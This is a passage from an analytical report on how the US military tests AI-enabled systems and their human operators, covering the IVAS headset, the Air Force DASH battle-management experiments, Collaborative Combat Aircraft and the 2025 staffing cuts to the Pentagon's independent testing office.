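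In a leaked copy of DOT&E's full report, 80 percent of the soldiers who felt discomfort noticed it after less than three hours, according to C4ISRNET's *Microsoft’s ‘mixed reality’ goggles left troops with headaches*. If more than half of the company had symptoms, then more than 40 percent would have been affected within the first three hours of a 72-hour mission.

The headset performed worse than existing equipment in this trial, but three missions by one company are too few to separate the equipment's effect from luck, fatigue or growing familiarity with the ground. The soldiers also knew their old equipment far better, so some of the gap might have closed with practice. The live-fire results are stronger evidence because soldiers repeated the same task with each set of equipment. A year later, DOT&E wrote that it had not been able to determine from the demonstration whether the headset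 was operationally effective.

An earlier test in 2022 had shown why technical measurements alone were not enough. After Microsoft worked on the display, its quality improved on some headsets, but the improvement did not make soldiers more satisfied with the sensors or better at detecting and recognizing enemy forces.

#### Early testing and an early commitment to buy

The Army had involved soldiers from the start. At the first event, soldiers and marines navigated across country, fired airsoft rifles and looked for targets in low light. Testers recorded whether participants completed their tasks, then asked them in surveys and focus groups whether they liked the headset. The Army classed the event as an experiment, so it wrote no operational test plan for DOT&E to approve.

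In December 2020, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment allowed the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets, provided that it fixed known problems and checked the fixes before fielding the headsets. In April 2021, soldiers compared the next version with their existing equipment, partly through a 48-hour company mission. DOT&E found then that the program had no adequate strategy for measuring whether the problems were getting smaller. DOT&E approved a strategy in May 2022, 17 months after the Army received permission to buy and the same month the main trial began.

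The program also had not defined a minimum level of user acceptance, according to a 2022 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general that Task & Purpose recounts. The Army could therefore survey hundreds of soldiers without an agreed point at which their dislike of the headset counted as failure.

After the 2022 trial, the Army decided to improve the low-light sensors and redesign the headset. Soldiers tried prototypes of the new version, IVAS 1.2, in January 2024, but the Army did no operational testing of it that fiscal year, according to DOT&E. The Army had scheduled an operational assessment for April 2025, but that month it approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to the defense company Anduril, canceled the assessment and began looking for a successor to IVAS. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* for fiscal year 2025 records that the Army does not intend to test,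 produce or field any version of IVAS.

The Army had invested nearly $2 billion by then. Seck reports in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* that GAO's 2026 assessment of weapons programs found that none of the three versions was ready for fielding and that the headsets would stay in a warehouse. The soldiers' trials had exposed the problems well before the program ended, but the trials would have saved more money if the Army had waited for good results before committing to buy.

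### DASH: battle managers with AI planning tools

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are experiments in which battle managers use AI tools to plan responses to threats. A battle manager directs aircraft and other forces during combat. For example, if an enemy aircraft approaches a tanker, the battle manager might send a fighter to intercept the enemy aircraft, move the tanker, or do both.

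The Air Force ran at least three of these experiments in Las Vegas in 2025. Software developers worked beside serving airmen, so they could change the tools quickly. The published results mostly concern speed and the number of options.

| Experiment | Comparison | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| First, announced in June | Battle managers with existing tools, then with new software | Average decision time fell to one-seventh |
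| Second, in July | Software compared with teams of people working alone | Recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times more options |
| September | Plans made with AI compared with manual planning | Tens of seconds, down from minutes or tens of minutes |

The first experiment had the most useful design for judging a human-machine team. According to ExecutiveGov, battle managers began by working through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training. Their results gave the Air Force a baseline for measuring what the new software added.

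The software in that experiment identified possible, permissible and desirable actions. *Aerospace America* reports the sevenfold reduction in decision time, along with more problems addressed and better solutions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) also claims that decision quality improved.

Because the baseline came first, battle managers had more practice by the time they used the new software. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole sevenfold reduction, but it could explain part of it. Having half the teams start with the software would have controlled for this. It would also be useful to know how the battle managers responded when the software wrongly treated an action as permissible, because accepting that mistake quickly would improve the average decision time.

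The second experiment, DASH 2, brought in scientists from the 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit that studies how people perform in military tasks. The experiment's best-known figures appear in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley, 2025), which reports that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than teams of people alone. These figures compare machines with people, so they don't show how well people performed with the machines' help.

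Producing more options can slow a decision down. Suppose a team working alone thinks of three options and the software offers 90. At ten seconds per option, a battle manager would need half a minute to review the team's list and 15 minutes to review the software's. In practice, the battle manager would probably look only at the top few. The quality of the decision would then depend on how well the software ranked the options and whether the battle manager noticed when a better one was further down.

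The September experiment has the same limit. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, AI produced usable courses of action in tens of seconds, where manual planning had taken minutes or tens of minutes. If a commander then needs five minutes to check a plan, cutting planning from ten minutes to 30 seconds shortens the whole decision from 15 minutes to five and a half. That is still a large gain, but the whole decision is less than three times as fast, even though planning alone is 20 times as fast.

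DASH 2 showed that companies can build planning tools that serving airmen can try in a realistic setting. Air Force Col. Jonathan Zall, who oversees capability integration for the Advanced Battle Management System, went further. Henley quotes him as saying that DASH 2 "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Tests to show that the tools improve decisions in combat would need finished software, ordinary units and an enemy who tries to mislead both the software and its users.

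DASH is therefore a promising source of methods for the formal tests of Cloud-Based Command and Control and its sister programs. The experiments do not replace an operational test, but they were small, fast and open to companies, which makes them good for finding confusing displays while they are still easy to change.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft: a missile shot and a missing pilot

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will carry weapons or sensors alongside crewed fighters. Anduril and General Atomics are building the first models. The Air Force has moved quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine described a 2025 planning graphic that listed an inventory objective of 1,000 aircraft.

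In the official test most directly relevant to the use of force, Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a "digital target", which existed only in software. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says the test showed the program's maturity and emphasizes that humans kept oversight of weapon release.

Firing a missile safely from a new aircraft is an important step, but it is mainly evidence about the aircraft and the weapon. The assurance about oversight does not show how well the overseer performed. In combat, the overseer may be a fighter pilot who is also flying an aircraft, talking on the radio and avoiding missiles.

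The pilot's workload matters because the two aircraft keep closing while the pilot decides whether to approve a shot. If each approaches at 300 meters per second, the distance between them shrinks by 600 meters every second. A pilot who needs six seconds to approve a shot loses 3.6 kilometers. One who is busy escaping another missile and needs 15 seconds loses nine kilometers, and may by then have missed the chance to fire first. Such a pilot will be tempted to approve requests without checking them, which a test with a calm supervisor on the ground would not reveal.

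The Air Force may already be studying how well pilots can supervise autonomous aircraft. It demonstrated human-machine teaming with such aircraft in July 2025, according to Aerospace America. DOT&E could also be reviewing the program's test plans without having published an article on it. The public evidence so far supports claims about the aircraft's progress, but not about pilots' ability to supervise it.

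### What outside reviewers have found

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied the Air Force's testing of AI before most of the current guidance existed. Their report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), called for more emphasis on human-system integration, including how people and AI work together. It also called for lasting funding, better data handling and a distinct culture of AI testing.

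The National Academies committee recommended that the Secretary of the Air Force appoint a champion for AI testing, at the level of a general or a senior civilian executive, to be responsible for all this. The champion should have extensive experience with both HSI and fast-changing software. This requirement was sensible, since a champion who knew only software might have improved the tests of models but not the tests of operators.

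The National Academies study also reported that the Air Force's developmental tests centered on safety of flight, and its operational tests on tactics and operating concepts. Both could easily miss whether a pilot can notice that software has misidentified a target, because the aircraft would still be safe to fly and the tactics could be sound if the identification were right.

Much of the guidance that the committee wanted now exists in CDAO's framework, DOT&E's manual on AI and the two guidebooks for developmental testers. DOT&E also sponsored research on testing AI, including ethical and responsible methods for evaluating weapons that use it, which is summarized in a report from a university research center (AIRC, 2025). The National Academies' study may have encouraged these efforts, but the Pentagon was already working on several of them, so the study's influence is hard to judge.

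Resources have been slower to follow. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2024 found that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against technologies such as AI, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). A year later, DOT&E was planning to study the gaps left by recent cuts to the testing workforce. It asked for more expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI. Those skills would help testers record what operators do, but explaining why operators do it also requires people who understand human performance.

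GAO has studied related problems more than how well operators perform with AI. It recommended that test policies require continuing input from users, which would help, and its findings on IVAS show what can happen when a program buys equipment that soldiers don't want. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, which examines the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, found slow progress and overly restrictive classification of data. Those are problems for AI planning tools too, but the report did not review how well people use such tools.

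### Why there is so little evidence

The simplest explanation for the gaps is that many programs are not ready for operational testing. This fits three of the programs in the table well. The air defense software was too immature for its planned assessment, the Navy had just received its first MQ-25 of the newer design, and the air-launched effects had not reached operational testing.

A system's immaturity is a weaker excuse for limited testing when troops are already using it. One reason DOT&E gave for judging some tests inadequate in fiscal year 2025 was a lack of operational testing before early fielding. Maven is the obvious example of early fielding among AI systems, since commands used it in combat before it became a program of record.

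The Army fielded and retired prototypes of a laser for shooting down drones without a public evaluation. It sent four prototypes overseas in February 2024, and DOT&E added the program to its oversight list the following month. Soldiers fired the weapon in an exercise in June 2025, after which the Army retired those prototypes. DOT&E had planned a report on the early fielding but dropped it because the Army was no longer pursuing the program. The laser was not an AI program, but the Army also develops AI through prototypes, and it could field and retire one of those without a public evaluation too.

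Some results are classified. DOT&E planned a classified report on the air defense software and has issued classified reports on systems such as the Navy's Aegis combat system. But it often acknowledges such reports in its public ones. The public article on Aegis gives the month of a classified report and the general reason one version was unsuitable, which was low reliability. If DOT&E had completed a formal evaluation of a prominent AI system, there would probably be some public trace of it, unless the program itself was secret. Secrecy therefore explains the missing details better than it explains the shortage of completed tests.

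The newness of the rules almost entirely explains why these articles do not use the phrase "human-machine teaming evaluation strategy", so its absence is weak evidence of anything. Fiscal year 2024 ended more than two months before DOT&E's manual on AI took effect in December 2024, so an article from that year could hardly describe compliance with it. In that year's report, DOT&E still called the manual "forthcoming". Fiscal year 2025 included less than ten months under the new manual, and existing programs did not have to apply it until they next updated their test strategies.

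The new rules do not account for why there is so little data on operators of any kind, because the older rules already called for tests with typical users. The Army used those older rules in 2022 to compare an infantry company with and without a headset. A program could run a trial like that without a special manual on AI, as long as it had soldiers, a baseline and a plan made early enough to pay for both.

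The remaining possibility is that some programs have neglected their operators. CDAO's criticism and DOT&E's repeated findings on HSI make this likely for at least some of the department's systems. They do not show which ones, and DOT&E's articles are too short to determine this. An article of two or three pages has to cover a program's history, tests, performance and cyber defenses, so it could easily omit a good plan for measuring operators.

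The record best supports immaturity as the reason results are missing for the three programs that DOT&E describes, and it doesn't show that any of them broke the rules. For Maven and Collaborative Combat Aircraft, there is too little public evidence to choose between the explanations.

DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2026 will be the first to cover a full year under the manual on AI, so it should be a better guide to compliance. But DOT&E has already promised to "reexamine and overhaul" its testing policy, guidance and manuals to suit the Pentagon's faster approach to buying weapons, so the rules could change again before the public learns how well programs followed the current ones.

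## Who checks that programs comply

Several officials can object when a program plans to field an AI-enabled system without properly testing the people who will use it. DOT&E has the strongest powers, but only over programs on its oversight list, and it has had far fewer staff since May 2025.

### From the test strategy to the fielding decision

The table shows who could object if the Army planned to test its armored vehicle's classifier thoroughly but to learn about the crews only from a questionnaire.

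| Point | Who decides | What they can block | If the program is off the oversight list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test strategy | DOT&E | The start of operational testing | The milestone decision authority approves the strategy |
| Operational test plan | DOT&E | The test itself and later changes to the plan | The service's test agency needs no approval from DOT&E |
| Test report | DOT&E writes its own | Full-rate production of a major program, until the report arrives | The test agency reports to its service chief and the program manager |
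| Fielding decision | Milestone decision authority | Fielding or further production | No change |
| Senior review, for certain autonomous weapons | Three top officials | Formal development, then fielding | No change |

DOT&E has most of its leverage before the test. Under the Department of Defense's instruction on operational testing, a DOT&E representative sits on the test team of every program the office oversees. While the test strategy is still a draft, the representative can ask that the test include a workload surge. The final strategy must normally reach DOT&E at least 30 days before the test or decision it supports.

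After the test, DOT&E can influence the decision on full production but cannot veto it. A major program must stay at low-rate production until DOT&E has sent its report to the Secretary and the defense committees. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* says the law requires the office's "signoff", which overstates the requirement because the instruction doesn't require the report to be favorable. For example, DOT&E could report that crews approved 27 of 30 false alerts in a surge, and the milestone decision authority could still approve full production.

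If the vehicle were off the list, the Army might not need anyone else's approval for its test plan. For example, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*, DOT&E no longer oversees operational testing of the Army's new XM7 rifle, though it still oversees the rifle's live-fire testing, which covers what a weapon does to its targets.

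The outside check on developmental testing is even weaker. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for only some of the major programs on the list. For the rest, the Under Secretary gives the milestone decision authority an independent analysis.

### What changes on the faster routes

If a program on the middle-tier route for rapid prototyping and fielding is on DOT&E's list, the office must approve its test strategy and relevant test plans before it leaves the planning phase. But Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026, so most did not need DOT&E's approval. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them.

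According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), DOT&E's action officers, who follow individual programs, worry that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee middle-tier and classified programs.

The urgent route is for equipment that the military can field in less than two years. It moves some testing to after deployment, and its test strategy must include a post-deployment assessment, user feedback and plans to correct faults.

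Software programs must deliver a first usable version within a year of obligating funds, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. The service's test agency decides whether a release needs a full initial operational test or a smaller assessment, and DOT&E approves that choice for programs on its list. The test agencies take part in the developers' testing only "as resources allow". A decision aid developed under these rules could change several times between trials with crews.

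### The 2025 cuts to DOT&E

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with at most one senior executive. He put its senior executives on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days. In his memo, published by the Department of Defense, he argued that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

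Sources differ on the office's earlier size. A letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites GAO's figure of 126 authorized civilian positions, while CBS News gives 118 civilian employees. A breakdown by area in GAO's report totals 89.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
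| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026, the office had recovered to about half its earlier size by the lower count, or just over a third by the higher one. The cyber team had regained most of its positions, but the land warfare team, which would presumably oversee the armored vehicle, had five of its original 19.

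The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, gives lower totals but a similar drop, from 251 to 152. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed its oversight.

The list of programs is shorter, but each remaining civilian position covers more of them. GAO's figures, excluding the front office, work out to 3.7 programs per civilian position before the cuts (265/72) and 4.6 in January 2026 (173/38). This rough measure omits military staff and contractors.

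Cuts to contractors probably accounted for much of the planned saving, because eliminating 96 civilian positions would save only about $29 million a year, even at $300,000 each. The largest known loss was support from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which manages the department's raw test data. CBS News reports that IDA received notice in June 2025 ending all its tasks for DOT&E. Action officers then lost access to the central test data for about two months. In June 2026, GAO described IDA as currently supplying analysis to the office, so at least some of the work had resumed.

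### Effects on AI and human-factors work

There is little direct evidence of how the cuts affected tests of AI or its operators. IDA had studied trust in automation for DOT&E, and the order to stop would have halted any similar research it was doing. Public accounts do not list the canceled tasks, so it is unclear whether IDA was doing any such research.

The clearest evidence concerns DOT&E's general capacity. Action officers told GAO that they had more programs to follow, including some outside their expertise. They also had less secure workspace, which made classified programs harder to oversee. Military Times reports one specific gap in expertise, electronic warfare, and GAO's summary does not mention AI or human factors. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not confirm a case of this.

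Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything Congress had assigned to the office. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, argued that the expert contractors were people "you can't just grab off the street", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. His point seems especially plausible for human-machine testing, which needs people who understand software, statistics and human performance. But these were predictions, and DOT&E maintained that it had continued to provide timely and rigorous evaluations in fiscal year 2025.

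DOT&E's loss of senior posts may also affect operator testing. According to the letter from Warren's office, GAO found that senior civilian deputies had put DOT&E "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs. Hegseth's order eliminated those posts, so an action officer who wants a general's program to find ten more crews now has the backing of less senior officials.

### CDAO's position

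CDAO cannot make up for a weaker DOT&E, because it has no power to stop a test or a fielding decision. In August 2025, the Pentagon placed CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office also oversees developmental testing. The move could help the department combine CDAO's HSI advice with the overlapping advice in the two guidebooks for developmental testers. But it also puts more of the testing advice under an official whose main job is to develop new technology.

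It is unclear how many people at CDAO still work on testing, or whether anyone is revising the 2024 frameworks. CDAO is now responsible for Maven, which gives it a practical reason to keep the frameworks up to date and a program of its own to defend.

### The 2026 orders to move faster

President Trump directed the military in June 2026 to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon's later orders on drones deal more with permissions, legal reviews and organization than with testing.

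Hegseth's guidance on counter-drone weapons, which he corrected on November 5, requires officials to record a "risk of inaction" whenever a request to use the weapons is delayed or denied. They must report each case to the task force that coordinates drone defenses. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes changes to the route for legal reviews but none to testing.

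The guidance could still affect how officials respond to test results. If an officer refused a request because crews kept mistaking friendly drones for hostile ones, that refusal would now go on record as a risk. Vincent does not describe a similar record for officers who approve a weapon too soon.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command raises the question of who would test its equipment. The command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, and Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Its organizers plan to talk to Congress by the end of 2026 about powers to buy equipment. If Congress does not act, they expect the Secretary to delegate powers he already has, according to Vincent. Testing is not among the milestones she lists.

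The existing instruction on operational testing applies to combatant commands, so the new command, like every other part of the department, would have to test through a designated agency. The services already have such agencies, but a command that starts buying its own drones would need to set one up or borrow one. Testers borrowed from a service would at least not report to the commander who wanted the drones.

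### Speed and independent testing

Hegseth summarized the argument for speed in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops without a new defense face danger while testers work, so a delay can kill people just as a bad display can. The Senate Appropriations Committee also criticizes the slow purchase of new technology and the "slow and incomplete" use of battlefield lessons in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

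*Test subject* reports that some former test officials also want reform. Amy Henninger, who became Director in March 2026, told senators before her confirmation that she favored combining developmental and operational tests and automating more of the work, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation*. Combining the tests could involve soldiers earlier, but automation would help less with tests of crews.

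Learning in the field can have benefits. In a hypothetical example, ten drones a month attack a base whose defenses stop half of them. A new system would stop 70 percent now, or 80 percent after six months of crew trials that lead to a better display.

| Choice | Drones that get through in two years |
|---|---|
| Wait for the trials, then field the improved system | 30 + 36 = 66 |
| Field now and never run the trials | 72 |
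| Field now, run the trials at the same time and then improve the system | 18 + 36 = 54 |

Fielding early gives the best result here only if the trials still take place. If the military skips them, it does worse over two years than if it had waited.

The example counts only the drones that get through, which the base would notice. Other mistakes are much harder to see in combat. A crew that shoots down a friendly drone may record it as a success, and a targeting team may never learn that a truck it approved as a target belonged to a farmer. In a trial, however, testers know from the start what each target is.

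Another argument for independent testing is that service testers, though they know their equipment well, work for the organization that wants to buy it. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after the M16 rifle failed in combat in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York air defense gun failed tests. LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's test center would "have the clout" to get problems fixed without DOT&E's annual report, which attracts attention from Congress and the press. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that money wasted on faulty weapons will eventually far exceed the savings from the cuts. This is plausible, although DOT&E's oversight did not prevent such waste on the Army's abandoned headset.

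### What Congress has required

Existing law protects DOT&E's role more clearly than it protects any particular test of AI operators. Congress passed section 904 of the fiscal year 2026 defense act after the cuts. According to the letter from Warren's office, the section requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, including money for outside research centers. The administration's next budget request would still cut the office's funding sharply.

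A broader law bars the Secretary from reducing the civilian workforce without an appropriate analysis of the effects. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce*, reports that GAO found the Pentagon had no plan to review the effects of eliminating about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to DOT&E "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced them. In August 2026, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse them. They wrote that the Pentagon had still not justified the cuts as of May, and asked whether staff shortages had shortened the oversight list and whether the services or industry had helped choose which programs to remove. The answers would help show whether programs were removed because they were low-risk or because someone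 wanted them off the list.

The letter also objected to the loss of public reports. On July 30, Henninger restricted access to 25 years of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since an enemy who learned that crews stop checking alerts during a surge of them would have reason to cause one. But the old reports had been public for years, and POGO has posted copies, so restricting them now offers little protection.

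Title 10 requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report with no controls on distribution. Another statute requires the Pentagon to make available to the public the reports it must by law send to Congress. POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal law. If the restriction continues, the public may not see the fiscal year 2026 report.

Congress could still strengthen these requirements in the defense act for fiscal year 2027. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were working on the final text in late November. The Senate committee's draft would go further than current law, with detailed requirements for operator control.
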